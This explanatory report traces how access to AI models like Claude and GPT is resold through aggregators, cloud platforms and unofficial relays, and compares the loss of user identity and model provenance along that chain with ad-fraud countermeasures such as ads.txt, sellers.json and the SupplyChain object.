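# Tracing who uses AI models through resellers and API wrappers, with lessons from online advertising

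## How access to AI models and advertising space is resold

Most software reaches large AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model and receive answers. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that ties it to a paying account. Some customers buy access directly from the company that runs the model, but many others buy it from an intermediary, meaning any business or person between that company and the end user. Intermediaries often buy from other intermediaries. After two or three such steps, the company may not know who wrote a request, and the user may have no good way to check which model answered it.

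Online advertising space is resold through a similar chain. Websites sell the space around their articles through automated marketplaces, and resellers buy and resell it while the page is still loading. Advertisers have often paid for space on sites they never meant to support. The advertising industry introduced public lists of authorised sellers in 2017 and has since added other checks, so there is now several years of evidence on the effects of such measures. AI companies are now writing rules for a similar problem.

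### One request, hop by hop

A student might type a chemistry question into a homework app that is a wrapper, meaning that the company behind it has no model of its own and sends the question to another company's model. The app's company might buy access from an aggregator, an openly run service that offers many companies' models through one API. The aggregator might then pass the request to a cloud platform that offers Claude. Many requests skip some of these steps, but the long route is useful to follow because some information is lost at nearly every step.

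The app company is the only party that deals with the student. It sees the student's account, payment card if the app charges, the network address of the phone or laptop, and the text of the question. The company largely chooses how much of this information it collects. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers who build on its models, recommends that users register and log in, suggests linking the service to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. An app that lets people try it without an account has little more than a network address and a browsing session.

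The app's server then makes a new request to the aggregator. The aggregator sees the app company's account, API key, prepaid balance and server address. It receives the full text but not the student's card details or network address.

The best-known aggregator is OpenRouter. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) reported traffic of more than 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one) and a community of over 10 million developers and companies. According to its home page, customers join by signing up with Google, GitHub or the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, buying credits and getting an API key. None of those logins requires proof of a legal name, so an aggregator can start out knowing little even about its direct customers.

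The student may still be traceable through an end-user identifier, a code that the app company may attach to let parties further up the chain tell users apart. This code is optional, according to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*. OpenRouter incorporates it into a hash, a scrambled string that stands in for the original, and never forwards the raw value. If the app company sends no code, all its users share one identity upstream, and a block triggered by one of them can apply to the whole account.

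The cloud platform comes next. For Claude Opus 5, OpenRouter lists routes through Google, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS. On the Bedrock route, AWS sees the aggregator's account, credentials and servers, plus the text. At best, it sees the homework app as a code and the student as part of a code.

AWS customers can buy Claude through two similar products, and their choice determines whether Anthropic receives the request. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares them. On Bedrock, AWS operates the infrastructure that runs the model and processes the data, which AWS states it does not share with Anthropic or any third party. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts and answers, while AWS handles billing and identity metadata. New customers of Claude Platform on AWS fill in a form with their organisation's name,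 entity type, country and intended use.

This split complicates any rule that requires "the model's operator" to know its users, since the operator may be a cloud company. It also makes the end-user identifier less useful. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, documentation from the rival aggregator Vercel, describes forwarding such an identifier with requests for Anthropic models even when Bedrock or Google's cloud serves them. Given what AWS promises about data sharing, an identifier sent through Bedrock presumably reaches AWS but not Anthropic.

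As a prompt passes from one company to the next, less information about the user goes with it, but the text stays intact, so the user is exposed to every company on the route. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the anoni.net community, describes a test of this exposure by the security company Dragos. Over several months, Dragos's researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of fake AWS login keys for an empty account. Nobody could use those keys without having read the prompt, so a login attempt showed the researchers which prompt had leaked. At least three of the companies running models showed signs of a leak. OpenRouter removed three providers from its service. It also removed the label promising that prompts are not routinely stored from 125 endpoints, each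 of which is one provider's entry point for one model. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The weak points were the companies that received prompts from it, which the people writing the prompts had in many cases never dealt with.

### Who is asking, and which model answers

This chain makes it hard to establish both who is asking and which model answers. The company running the model is usually the one that wants to know the user's identity, but that information is gradually lost as the request travels up the chain. The second question concerns model provenance, meaning evidence that the model named to the user is the one that produced the answer. The user lacks this evidence because information about the model is gradually lost as the answer comes back down.

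The standard tool for identifying customers is know-your-customer (KYC), a term from banking for the duty to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. For direct customers, this can range from a form in which an organisation describes itself to an inspection of documents. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab who writes on the resale of American models in China, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. This ties an account to a face and a document on the day of the check, but it cannot establish who uses the account later or whether the person who passed is a front for somebody else.

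KYC establishes nothing directly about the customer's own customers. Even if Anthropic verifies the aggregator thoroughly, including its company registration, it learns nothing about the student. For that, it would need the aggregator to have checked the app company, the app company to have checked the student, and both to pass information up the resale chain.

Intermediaries currently send the model operator at most an end-user identifier, a code that is deliberately uninformative. Anthropic asks for an opaque string and rules out names, email addresses and phone numbers, according to the description reproduced in RubyDoc.info's *Anthropic::Models::Metadata*. Such a code lets an operator see that the same user sent a hundred suspicious requests and act against that user alone. But the operator cannot identify the person without the intermediary's help, and there is no reason for codes from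 two different apps to match, even when the same person uses both. For visitors who have not signed in, OpenAI and Vercel both suggest sending a session ID, so someone who starts a new session may well look like a new user. OpenAI recommends these codes but does not require them, and an intermediary that wants to hide its users can make them up.

The user receives some text and a model's name, and any intermediary on the route can change either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "model provenance integrity" for an unbroken link between the model a customer pays for and the system that writes the answers. A dishonest reseller can break this link by sending the request to a cheaper model and relabelling the answer. Honest services also reroute requests, but they do so by published rules. For example, OpenRouter switches to another provider when one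 goes down, and Vercel describes fallbacks from one model to another.

Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the other. A reseller could check every customer's passport and still serve them all a cheap substitute, or it could relay the genuine model to thousands of anonymous customers.

### Authorised and unauthorised intermediaries

To a programmer, an official aggregator and an illicit relay look nearly the same, since both accept a request, forward it and return the answer. Qian notes that transfer stations, the unofficial relays that resell model access mostly to users in China, sound functionally identical to OpenRouter. But OpenRouter works under transparent agreements with the model companies, while transfer stations exist to get around those companies' restrictions.

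Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, set criteria for identifying such services so they could audit them. They define a shadow API as a resold endpoint that claims to serve an official model, evades regional limits and hides its upstream route. The criteria compare it with what they call a documented channel.

| Criterion | Documented channel | Shadow API |
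|---|---|---|
| Route to the model | Publicly documented | Not documented |
| Key that reaches the model | The user's own | The intermediary's |
| Legal entity | A company anyone can verify | Typically an individual |
| Registration number | Business or internet registry | Rarely disclosed |
| Legal documents | Terms, service agreement, privacy policy | Often absent |
| Regions | Authorised regions only | Bypasses restrictions |
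| Payment | Corporate invoice | Personal Alipay, WeChat or dollar payment |

No single row of the table is enough to classify a service. Zhang and colleagues count a service as a shadow API only if it gives access to proprietary models in restricted regions, sells that access on the intermediary's own credentials or credits, and does not document its upstream route. They exclude OpenRouter because it discloses its routing, although it sells its own credits, which on the key criterion alone would put it closer to the right-hand column. They also exclude Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and relays that people host themselves and run on their own keys.

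Access can also be documented without being authorised. Only the model company can authorise it, and until recently outsiders often had to infer authorisation from general terms of service. OpenAI has now made its requirements explicit. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), since 20 November 2026 any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models has needed the company's review and approval, while an app that only uses a model inside its own features does not need approval on that ground alone. The aggregator in the student's chain would therefore need approval for OpenAI's models, but the homework app would not. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, says approved services must keep safeguards that match OpenAI's own, investigate possible violations, and coordinate enforcement.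 Huxiu takes coordination to mean that a user banned by one service should not be able to continue at another. Today's opaque codes would not be enough for this, because they were not designed to match across services.

Approving an intermediary gives the model company some information about that intermediary, but does not by itself identify the intermediary's users. If an approved service has lax sign-up checks, the model company could still have many users it can't identify.

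### One advertisement, hop by hop

*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) describes how advertising space is usually sold when somebody opens a web page. The website, or publisher, works with a supply-side platform, a company that offers the page's empty ad slots for sale. The platform lists each slot on an ad exchange, a marketplace that auctions advertising space while the page loads. Demand-side platforms bid for the slot on behalf of advertisers.

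The auction runs without a person reviewing individual sales. The exchange sends the buying platforms a description of the slot. Each platform uses what it knows about the page and the visitor to estimate the slot's value to its advertisers, then returns a bid. The exchange picks a winner, generally the highest bidder, and the winner's ad appears on the page.

Resale makes it harder to identify who is selling an ad slot. An exchange or another dealer may take a slot from one marketplace and offer it on the next, and Vekaria and colleagues note that a single showing of an ad often goes through several auctions, some in parallel and some one after another. At each step, the exchange identifies the party it will pay by a seller ID, the account number it gives to anyone who sells space through it. The ID should lead to the website's owner when the website sells directly, but may lead only to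 a supply-side platform when that platform sells on behalf of many websites.

The seller also tells the buying platform which website the ad is supposed to run on, much as whoever returns an AI model's answer states which model produced it. Vekaria and colleagues illustrate the risk that the website name is false with a disreputable site that an exchange would not accept as a direct seller. The site signs up with a supply-side platform that the exchange trusts, the platform offers the slot under its own seller ID, and the bid request names a more respectable site from the same pool. The advertiser bids to appear on the respectable site, but its ad runs on the disreputable one.

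### What the two chains have in common

AI access and advertising space are both resold through fast, automated chains in which each party knows little beyond its immediate neighbours. An ad exchange knows the account it pays, and a cloud platform knows the account it bills. Qian finds the same pattern in the unofficial market for AI access, where most participants run one or two links in the chain and never meet the rest. Unrelated websites can hide behind a shared seller ID, just as unrelated users can hide behind a shared API key. These similarities make advertising's record worth studying before anyone writes identity rules for AI, though how far its lessons apply should be judged from the measured results.

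The main difference is that an advertiser cannot tell who is selling the ad space it buys, whereas an AI company cannot tell who is using the model it sells access to. Model provenance is the exception, because what is hidden is again on the seller's side. A cheap model can be sold under a famous model's name, much as ad space on a junk website can be sold under a newspaper's name.

Vekaria and colleagues point out that when a website puts another publisher's seller ID in its ad requests, the payment goes to that publisher. Websites that want to profit from a shared ID therefore need a cooperating publisher or a common intermediary to divide the revenue. Someone who uses another person's API key needs no such arrangement, because the provider bills the key's owner.

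## ads.txt and the sale of counterfeit advertising space

Domain spoofing is the sale of ad space under the name of a website it does not come from. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019) describes two versions. In one, the ad runs on a real but much less valuable site. In the other, the seller invents the ad space and uses a program to imitate a reader. Both worked because advertisers could not find out which companies a publisher had allowed to sell its space, so anyone could claim to be selling CNN's.

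### Methbot and the Financial Times

Methbot, a scheme that the security company White Ops exposed in December 2016, sold advertising space that did not exist. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud* (2021) describes how Aleksandr Zhukov ran it. From September 2014 to December 2016, his supposed advertising network took money from other networks to place ads, mostly video, on websites. Instead, he rented more than 2,000 servers in data centres and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages while reporting the web addresses of more than 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times. The servers imitated people by scrolling, moving a mouse and stopping videos halfway. Zhukov also leased over 765,000 IP addresses and registered IP addresses in the names of large American internet providers, so that the traffic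 seemed to come from homes and offices.

Early estimates of Methbot's revenue were far too high. According to Krebs on Security (2016), White Ops put it at $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day by multiplying the number of fake ad views the network could serve by an average price of $13 per thousand. At that price, the 200 to 300 million daily views that Fortune (2016) reported would come to at most $3.9 million. The Justice Department put the victims' payments at just over $7 million for the whole scheme, less than three days' revenue at White Ops's lowest figure. White Ops had estimated Methbot's potential revenue, but many later accounts, including Bashir and colleagues' paper, repeated the number as actual revenue.

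In May 2017, five months after the exposure, the advertising industry's standards body, the IAB Tech Lab, introduced ads.txt, a public file in which a website lists who may sell its space. The Financial Times adopted it that September and, at about the same time, looked for counterfeit sales of its own space. It could recognise them easily because it sold display ads through only two exchanges and no video ads through automated markets, so any automated offer of FT video had to be fake. *The FT warns advertisers after discovering high levels of domain spoofing*, published by the trade publication Digiday, reports that the newspaper found false FT display space on 10 exchanges and false video space on 15, offered by 300 accounts. The newspaper valued the counterfeits at £1 million a month.

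Other publishers soon found the same thing. Digiday's *News UK finds high levels of domain spoofing* reported that News UK, which owns The Sun and The Times, halted its automated sales for two hours one night in December 2017 and still counted 2.9 million bids an hour on space sold under its papers' names. That month, Digiday also reported a study by the consultant Matthew Goldstein, who compared 16 publishers' own records with data from buying platforms. For the worst-affected publisher, only one in 400 video ad views on offer was genuine. Goldstein estimated that advertisers were spending $3.5 million a day on fake video space across the group. That averages more than $6 million a month per publisher, about five times the FT's estimate for itself. The sums are therefore best treated as rough, but the evidence that fake offers were common is much stronger.

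### The record and the buyer's check

An ads.txt file sits at the root of a website, where anyone can download it. Each line authorises one account on one exchange. Bashir and colleagues reproduce this line from CNN's file as it stood in May 2019:

`google.com, pub-7439281311086140, DIRECT, f08c47fec0942fa0`

| Field | Value in CNN's line | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Seller domain | google.com | The exchange or supply-side platform that may sell the space |
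| Seller ID | pub-7439281311086140 | The account on that exchange that receives the money |
| Relationship | DIRECT | CNN controls the account itself |
| Certification ID (optional) | f08c47fec0942fa0 | The exchange's number with an industry certification body |

The third field can also be RESELLER. Google's *Declare authorized sellers* explains that this means the publisher has authorised another company to control the account and resell the space. CNN's file had such a line for an account on the exchange PubMatic.

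A buying platform has milliseconds to respond to an offer, so it must collect the files beforehand. Each offer includes a website, an exchange and a seller ID, and the platform searches that website's file for a line that matches both the exchange and the ID. If a stranger offers "CNN" space through his own account on Google's exchange, the exchange matches but the ID does not, and the platform should refuse to bid. If the line exists, the platform can bid, though some buyers accept only DIRECT sellers. If the website has no file, the platform cannot tell whether the seller is genuine and has to follow the buyer's policy. An empty file, such as the one YouTube posted, means nobody may sell the site's space.

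This check confirms that CNN allows a particular account to sell its space, but not that the slot on offer is on CNN's site, because the seller still supplies the site's name. A company on CNN's list could pass the check while selling another site's space as CNN's. A list of authorised AI resellers would have the same weakness, since a listed reseller could still substitute a different model. In 2019 the IAB Tech Lab was working on an upgrade, ads.cert, that would let publishers sign each offer cryptographically.

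### Adoption and compliance from 2018 to 2019

Bashir and colleagues ran the first large study of the standard over time. They downloaded ads.txt files 26 times between January 2018 and April 2019, starting from the 100,000 most popular websites in the Alexa ranking. They also sent an automated Chrome browser to each site's home page and 15 of its other pages. The browser recorded which company's code had loaded another company's code, and from this the researchers reconstructed the chain of companies behind each ad. This gave them 135 million chains for ads sold by auction.

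By April 2019, 20% of the top 100,000 sites had an ads.txt file, up from 13% at the start. Many of the others had no reason to publish one, because they carried no ads or did not sell them through exchanges. Among sites that sold ads by auction, adoption was 62%, up from 47% a year earlier. Among those in the top thousand, which are the most worth impersonating, it was 87%.

To measure compliance, Bashir and colleagues checked, for each pair of neighbouring companies in a chain, whether the website's file listed the seller. The share of publishers with a file that had no unauthorised sales in the sample rose from 46% in April 2018 to 77% a year later. The remaining violations tended to occur about one step further from the publisher than authorised sales did, after the space had already been sold.

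The buyers in those unauthorised sales included large exchanges that had publicly supported strict enforcement. AppNexus, Google, OpenX and Rubicon Project all appear as buyers among the 20 most widespread violating pairs. OpenX bought from the ad company JustPremium on 138 websites where the two appeared together, and none of those sites listed JustPremium in its ads.txt file. Some of these cases may be false alarms, because exchanges often operate under several domain names and the researchers matched those names partly by hand, but it would take many matching errors to explain the whole list.

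The files contained many mistakes. Across all 26 crawls, publishers listed 2,381 different seller domains, but only 1,035 of them were registered. Many of the rest were misspellings, such as "rubicnproject.com" for Rubicon Project's domain. Up to a fifth of the 1,035 may also have been wrong, though each of these doubtful names appeared in only one file. A misspelled line mostly hurts the publisher, because it fails to authorise a real seller, but it also gives buyers a reason not to enforce the standard strictly. Digiday's *Guardian US test underlines need for advertisers to enforce ads.txt* reports that such errors were one reason the advertising group Publicis had not yet limited all its clients' automated spending to authorised sellers.

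None of this measures fraud, as Bashir and colleagues acknowledge. To measure it, they would have needed to run experiments as a publisher or see an exchange's internal data. They tried to become a publisher, but every exchange they contacted turned them away because their site did not have millions of visitors a month. Their method also could not have caught much spoofing, because the browser visited genuine websites and counterfeit space is, by definition, elsewhere. The compliance test matched the names of exchanges, not individual accounts, so an impostor with an account on an exchange that the publisher listed would have looked legitimate.

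### Why publishers adopted it quickly

Publishing an ads.txt file costs almost nothing, and Google gave websites a strong reason to do so. In November 2017 its buying platform, now called Display & Video 360, began blocking unauthorised sellers of space in the name of any site that had a file, according to *New ads.txt-only inventory control in Display & Video 360* (Maurer, 2018). The platform kept buying space in the name of sites without a file from any seller, so those sites lost no sales.

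In June 2018 Google followed other buying platforms in offering a setting that excluded websites with no ads.txt file, and it announced that this would become the default by the end of the year. AdExchanger reports that advertisers who had chosen the setting themselves accounted for only 15% of purchases on the platform. Once the default changed, however, a website without a file would lose the income from every buyer who did not opt out.

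Google missed its deadline for the new default. In April 2019, Khan (2019) announced in *Protect your budget and your brand with Display & Video 360* that it would start in August, four months after Bashir and colleagues' last crawl, so the growth they measured came before the default took effect. Google's existing filters and the prospect of the change probably explain much of that growth, though nobody has separated their effects from those of other buyers or publishers' own alarm about spoofing. Khan reported that ads.txt files authorised over 93% of the web ad space available on the platform by April 2019, up from just over 80% the previous July.

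Bashir and colleagues also found that only 59% of the websites selling through Google's exchange had an ads.txt file. This is consistent with Khan's count, which was of ad space rather than websites, because the largest sites have the most space to sell and were the most likely to have adopted the standard.

By default, new campaigns still buy only from authorised direct sellers and resellers, according to Google's *Authorized Digital Sellers*. Advertisers can include sites without an ads.txt file at their own risk. The rules are looser for television apps, because the platform bids regardless of the advertiser's choice when a device does not support the app version of ads.txt.

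*Adoption of Supply Chain Transparency Standards in Europe* (Wakefield, 2025), published by the trade association IAB Europe, reports that at least 72.64% of 2,054 sampled European online news publishers had an ads.txt file. True adoption among publishers that need one is probably higher, because the sample included some that may not sell by auction and because some downloads failed for technical reasons. The figure can't be compared directly with the 62% from 2019, which covered all kinds of websites. Formatting errors have become rare, with 99.83% of lines valid, but some validly formatted lines misspelled the name of the exchange.

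### Whether spoofing fell

The best direct test took place in the first quarter of 2018, when Guardian US bought ads on its own website. It worked with Google and the advertising consultancy MightyHive to trace the money back to the publisher. MightyHive's *We tested whether ads.txt matters by following the money* (2018) gives the share of spending that reached legitimate sellers:

| Buying platform | Display ads | Video ads |
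|---|---|---|
| Google's, buying only from authorised sellers | 100% | 100% |
| A second platform, with no ads.txt filter | 99% | 28% |

For video, 72% of the unfiltered money went to counterfeit sellers. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, although the Guardian did not disclose how much it spent. The two purchases also ran on different platforms, which could explain some of the difference, and Google had an interest in the result. The test is still good evidence that the filter protects a buyer who uses it, at least on a site with an accurate ads.txt file. It does not show whether the counterfeiters earned less overall or just sold to buyers without a filter.

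In late October 2017, the Financial Times spent $500 on ad space labelled as its own and found that 24 of the 25 exchanges that had been selling counterfeit FT space had stopped, according to Digiday's *The Financial Times got 24 ad exchanges to stop spoofing its site*. But the newspaper had demanded that exchanges stop and had told 11,000 advertising contacts about the problem, so the change can't be credited to ads.txt alone. Jessica Barrett, then its head of automated ad sales, gave the spread of ads.txt as one likely reason the exchanges cooperated.

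There is very little evidence of how ads.txt affected the market as a whole. Bashir and colleagues cite a claim by the fraud-detection company Pixalate that it had reduced ad fraud by 10%. Even if correct, that is a modest effect, and the figure covers more than spoofing. Repeating Goldstein's study would have given much better evidence. At the time of the first study, Google and the publishers had discussed repeating it the following year to see whether adoption had reduced unauthorised selling, but they had not set a date.

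### How 404bot passed the check

Some fraudsters responded by getting onto the lists. Integral Ad Science's *IAS Threat Lab Calls for Industry To Update Ads.txt Files* (February 2020) described a scheme called 404bot, which had been running since 2018. The company, which sells fraud detection, estimated that 404bot had affected more than 1.5 billion video ads and cost advertisers over $15 million. That is about $10 per thousand ads, so the cost figure may well be views multiplied by an average price, like the Methbot estimate. The announcement also credits ads.txt with a "dramatic decline" in abuse but gives no figure.

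According to AdExchanger's account of the scheme, a few hundred websites had authorised a seller linked to 404bot. The seller mixed genuine ad space from those sites with fake space under the same names. The fake offers used addresses for pages that did not exist on the publisher's site, often with titles taken from real articles elsewhere, and bots viewed the ads. A buyer who checked ads.txt would have found the seller on the list and gone ahead.

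The affected sites all had very long ads.txt files. Bashir and colleagues had already found that files were growing. The median number of valid lines rose from 25 to 40 between April 2018 and April 2019, and a third of publishers had at least 100. One site, arcamax.com, had 3,617 lines, most of them for resellers, covering 168 exchanges and platforms. Each extra line may bring in another bidder and a little more revenue, but a publisher with thousands of lines is unlikely to know who is behind each account. Identifying the account holders is even harder when unrelated sites share a seller ID.

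Integral Ad Science advised publishers to keep auditing their ads.txt files. Buyers can also look for page addresses that do not exist, or compare the address in the offer with the page where the ad actually appears. This comparison would catch misdeclared space even from an authorised seller, but large companies have failed to act on mismatches. Adalytics, which investigates online advertising, found that Rubicon Project, PubMatic, TripleLift and others had served ads on websites owned by the newspaper group Gannett where the declared address did not match the real one.

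## sellers.json, the SupplyChain object and shared seller accounts

An ads.txt file shows which accounts may sell a website's advertising space, but not who owns those accounts. In July 2019 the IAB Tech Lab published two standards to fill this gap. One is sellers.json, a public file in which an ad exchange lists the sellers it pays. The other is the SupplyChain object, a list of the sellers and resellers involved in a single offer of advertising space, which is attached to that offer. Together with ads.txt, these standards were meant to let a buyer verify every company between itself and the website.

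### The recursive check

IAB Tech Lab's *Sellers.json* requires an exchange to list every seller it pays, normally with the seller's ID, type, legal name and business domain. A seller of type PUBLISHER owns the sites whose ad space it sells, while an INTERMEDIARY sells ad space that belongs to others. An account used for both has the type BOTH. A company may hold several IDs on the same exchange, but each ID must belong to only one company, the one that receives the money.

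The SupplyChain object travels with the offer. Each platform that handles the money adds an entry, called a node, before passing the offer on. The node gives the platform's domain and the seller ID of the account that supplied the space. The list of nodes therefore starts near the website and ends next to the buyer.

Google's *Bid transparency with the SupplyChain object* includes an example of a website that sells through a management company with an account on Google's exchange. With invented names and shortened IDs, the two nodes look like this:

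| Node | Platform | Seller ID | What the platform's sellers.json lists for that ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | manager.example | C7 | PUBLISHER, smallpaper.example |
| 2 | google.com | M1 | INTERMEDIARY, manager.example |

Vekaria and colleagues describe the check as recursive, because the buyer works backwards and repeats the same lookup at each node:

1. The offer came from Google, so the buyer starts with the last node and looks up M1 in Google's sellers.json. M1 belongs to an intermediary whose domain is manager.example.
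2. That domain should match the platform in the previous node, and it does. The buyer opens manager.example's own sellers.json and looks up C7, which belongs to a publisher. In a longer chain, the buyer would repeat this step until it reached a publisher.
3. The buyer opens the ads.txt file on smallpaper.example and looks for both accounts. The site should list C7 on manager.example as DIRECT and M1 on google.com as RESELLER.

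Google warns that if the site has left out the first of those lines, buyers may treat the ad space as unauthorised even though the chain is complete.

This check can catch a hidden reseller. If another company bought the space from manager.example and offered it on Google without adding a node for the extra sale, its Google account would lead to its own domain instead of manager.example, and the buyer would see the mismatch. As with ads.txt, buyers work from saved copies of the files. The specification's default is to refresh them after seven days.

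### Confidential entries and incomplete chains

The check fails if a name is missing, and the standard lets an exchange mark a seller as confidential and publish only the seller's ID and type. Google's *Identifying sellers through Sellers.json* explains that some publishers have accounts in their personal names and may want privacy. Google also advises buyers not to base purchases on whether a seller is confidential. Google names intermediaries by default, and those on AdSense, its service for website owners, have no setting to hide their names. The missing name in Google's file is therefore usually the website owner's, which the buyer needs for the last step.

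*The Devil is in the Details* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023) found that Google had issued about 1.28 million seller IDs by March 2023 and listed 76% of them as confidential. This setting can reasonably hide a blogger's name, but it also protects sites that advertisers would avoid if they knew who ran them. Some networks hide all their sellers, as the Russian network MyTarget did with its 4,877, whereas GumGum named all of its own.

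Buyers may also receive an incomplete chain. PPC Land's *SupplyChain object* explains that the object's "complete" flag is 1 if the chain runs back to the owner of the site and 0 if it does not. A 0 therefore means that at least one earlier seller is missing. Sellers declare the value themselves, so a buyer who receives a 1 still has to do the lookups.

When Vekaria and colleagues examined offers captured on misinformation websites in 2022, only 20.5% included a SupplyChain object. Each object had a single node, and only 19% of those nodes led to the website where the researchers had captured the offer. So about 4% of all the offers could be traced to the right website this way. The share across the whole market was probably higher, because misinformation sites have more reason than most to obscure their identity. The researchers also could not see nodes that exchanges added later on their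 own servers, but a later node cannot correct a first node that leads to the wrong site.

The IAB Tech Lab was still revising the system in 2026. *IAB Tech Lab Releases SupplyChain v1.1* (Winslow, 2026) describes a June update meant to help advertisers understand how offers are created and routed, though MediaPost's *IAB Tech Lab Proposes Significant Changes To Supply-Path Optimization* (2026) calls it a proposal. In September, the organisation asked for comments on voluntary guidance that covers gaps in the SupplyChain data buyers receive, among other problems (Rijo, 2026, *IAB Tech Lab sets rules to curb duplicate ad bid requests industry-wide*).

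### How an unrelated site passes every check

Even a complete chain with every name filled in can mislead a buyer when websites share a seller ID. Websites that share an ID form a pool, and many pools are legitimate because a company can manage several websites through one account. In dark pooling, unrelated websites share a seller ID, which hides where an ad will appear.

Vekaria and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary sports site, sportsnews.example. An exchange vets the site and gives it a seller ID. The site's owner also has a subsidiary, nbanews.example, which uses the same ID with the exchange's approval. Both sites list the account as DIRECT in their ads.txt files.

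The owner then makes a deal with fakesportsnews.example, an unrelated site that the exchange would have rejected for its low quality. The low-quality site copies the same line into its own ads.txt file and uses the ID in its offers. The exchange pays the owner of sportsnews.example, who keeps a cut and passes the rest to fakesportsnews.example.

A buyer who receives an offer from the low-quality site finds the ID in the exchange's sellers.json and the matching line in the site's ads.txt file. The chain has one node and leads back to a vetted publisher. Every required check passes, and the buyer assumes the exchange has vetted the site. This is not necessarily domain spoofing, because the offer may give the site's true name. In that case, a buyer who has already blocked fakesportsnews.example can still avoid it, but a buyer who has never heard of the site gets no warning.

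One possible remedy is a stricter rule requiring the domain in sellers.json to match the website in the offer. The table shows the effects this rule would have.

| Check | sportsnews.example | nbanews.example (subsidiary) | fakesportsnews.example (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange lists the seller ID | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The site's ads.txt lists the account as DIRECT | Pass | Pass | Pass |
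| The domain in sellers.json matches the site | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The stricter rule rejects both the fake site and the legitimate subsidiary. sellers.json lists one business domain per account, and Google says a seller ID represents the company it pays, not each individual site. To tell the two sites apart, a buyer would need to know who owns them or whether the exchange has vetted both.

In 2022, the IAB Tech Lab tried to supply the ownership information by adding a field to ads.txt, OWNERDOMAIN, that buyers can compare with the publisher's domain in sellers.json (*Ads.txt 1.1 Implementation Guide*, 2022). The subsidiary could now name sportsnews.example as its owner and pass a stricter check. However, each website writes its own ads.txt file, so fakesportsnews.example could name the same owner. It would have to make an explicit false claim, which might deter some sites and would make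 others easier to expose, but the buyer would still need confirmation from the supposed owner or the exchange.

Papadogiannakis and colleagues propose putting that confirmation in sellers.json. The exchange would publish a list of the websites allowed to use each DIRECT account and cap their number. This would solve the problem in the example if the exchange checked the list. But exchanges would have to do more vetting, which would exclude ad space they earn money from.

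### How common shared accounts are

To find out how many sites share accounts in practice, Vekaria and colleagues began with 669 websites that several fact-checking and media-rating sources classed as misinformation. They also checked the 100,000 most popular websites and downloaded ads.txt files from the roughly 20,000 that had one, then collected the sellers.json files of the exchanges and resellers involved. In February 2022 they found roughly 79,000 seller IDs that appeared in more than one site's ads.txt file. On average, 70 websites shared each of these IDs, and nearly 9,000 shared the most widely used one.

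Many of these 79,000 pools are legitimate. The researchers used a public list of website owners and found that about 37,000 of them had sites with different owners. Even some of those were openly run reseller accounts, which are supposed to serve many publishers. In others, a site may have copied somebody else's ID to look more reputable, without receiving any money through it.

About 11% of the pools contained a misinformation site. Of these pools, 85% had more than one owner, compared with 41% of the rest. They averaged 412 sites, compared with 20 for the rest. Vekaria and colleagues think this supports the idea that misinformation sites use large mixed pools to disguise their ad space. But a larger pool is more likely to contain any particular kind of site, so the difference in size is weak evidence that misinformation sites seek out large pools.

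The researchers could not identify the account's owner for many pools. Confidentiality explained only about 3,400 of these cases. In 20,900, the exchange's sellers.json did not list the ID, and in another 16,500 the account belonged to a company that should have had a public sellers.json file but did not. Even if Google made every confidential seller public, buyers would still be unable to complete many checks.

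To confirm that misinformation sites were actually using shared accounts, the researchers loaded each of the 669 sites twice in an automated browser. They searched the advertising traffic for known seller IDs and compared each ID's registered owner with the site that had sent it. They found 297 pools on 38 ad exchanges. Google had issued the IDs for 120 of the pools and PubMatic for 48. The researchers confirmed that 203 of the 297 were dark pools, meaning they mixed sites with different owners, and that 15 were not. They could not classify the other 79. Two visits per site would certainly have missed some dark pools.

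Some of the pools came from an official Google programme, Multiple Customer Management, which lets approved partners manage advertising for many publishers. The researchers linked 15 pools and 27 misinformation sites to it, although Google's policies prohibited ads beside the kinds of claims those sites made. Public documents did not make clear whether Google or the partner was supposed to vet each site.

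Google's guidance now requires partners who sell through their own account to supply a separate ID for each publisher they manage. The SupplyChain object then has one node for the publisher and one for the partner, as in the smallpaper.example case. This should make such pools much easier for buyers to see, as long as partners supply accurate IDs.

### Reputable brands on misinformation sites

Vekaria and colleagues also visited the 669 sites ten times to see which companies advertised there. They clicked on the ads to identify the advertisers, identified many of the remaining ones by hand, and found 2,068 brands. Of these, 55 had websites among the world's 1,000 most popular, which the researchers used as a rough measure of reputation. The list included Nike, Microsoft, Samsung and Harvard.

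More than half of the misinformation sites that were in at least one dark pool carried ads from these reputable brands, compared with less than a third of the other misinformation sites, a difference of nearly 20 percentage points.

Dark pooling may well help these sites sell to reputable advertisers, but the comparison can't show how much of that difference it caused. The comparison doesn't adjust for the sites' popularity, and a popular site probably attracts more brands and more offers to join a pool. A site that shows more ads also gives researchers more chances to spot both a shared ID and a famous brand.

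The brands' replies are better evidence that something had gone wrong. The researchers wrote to all 55 brands, and 11 replied. Eight had not known about the ads and did not want them there. Four used a brand-safety service, which is supposed to keep ads off unsuitable sites. One said the misinformation site was missing from the logs its buying platform had given it, and suspected dark pooling.

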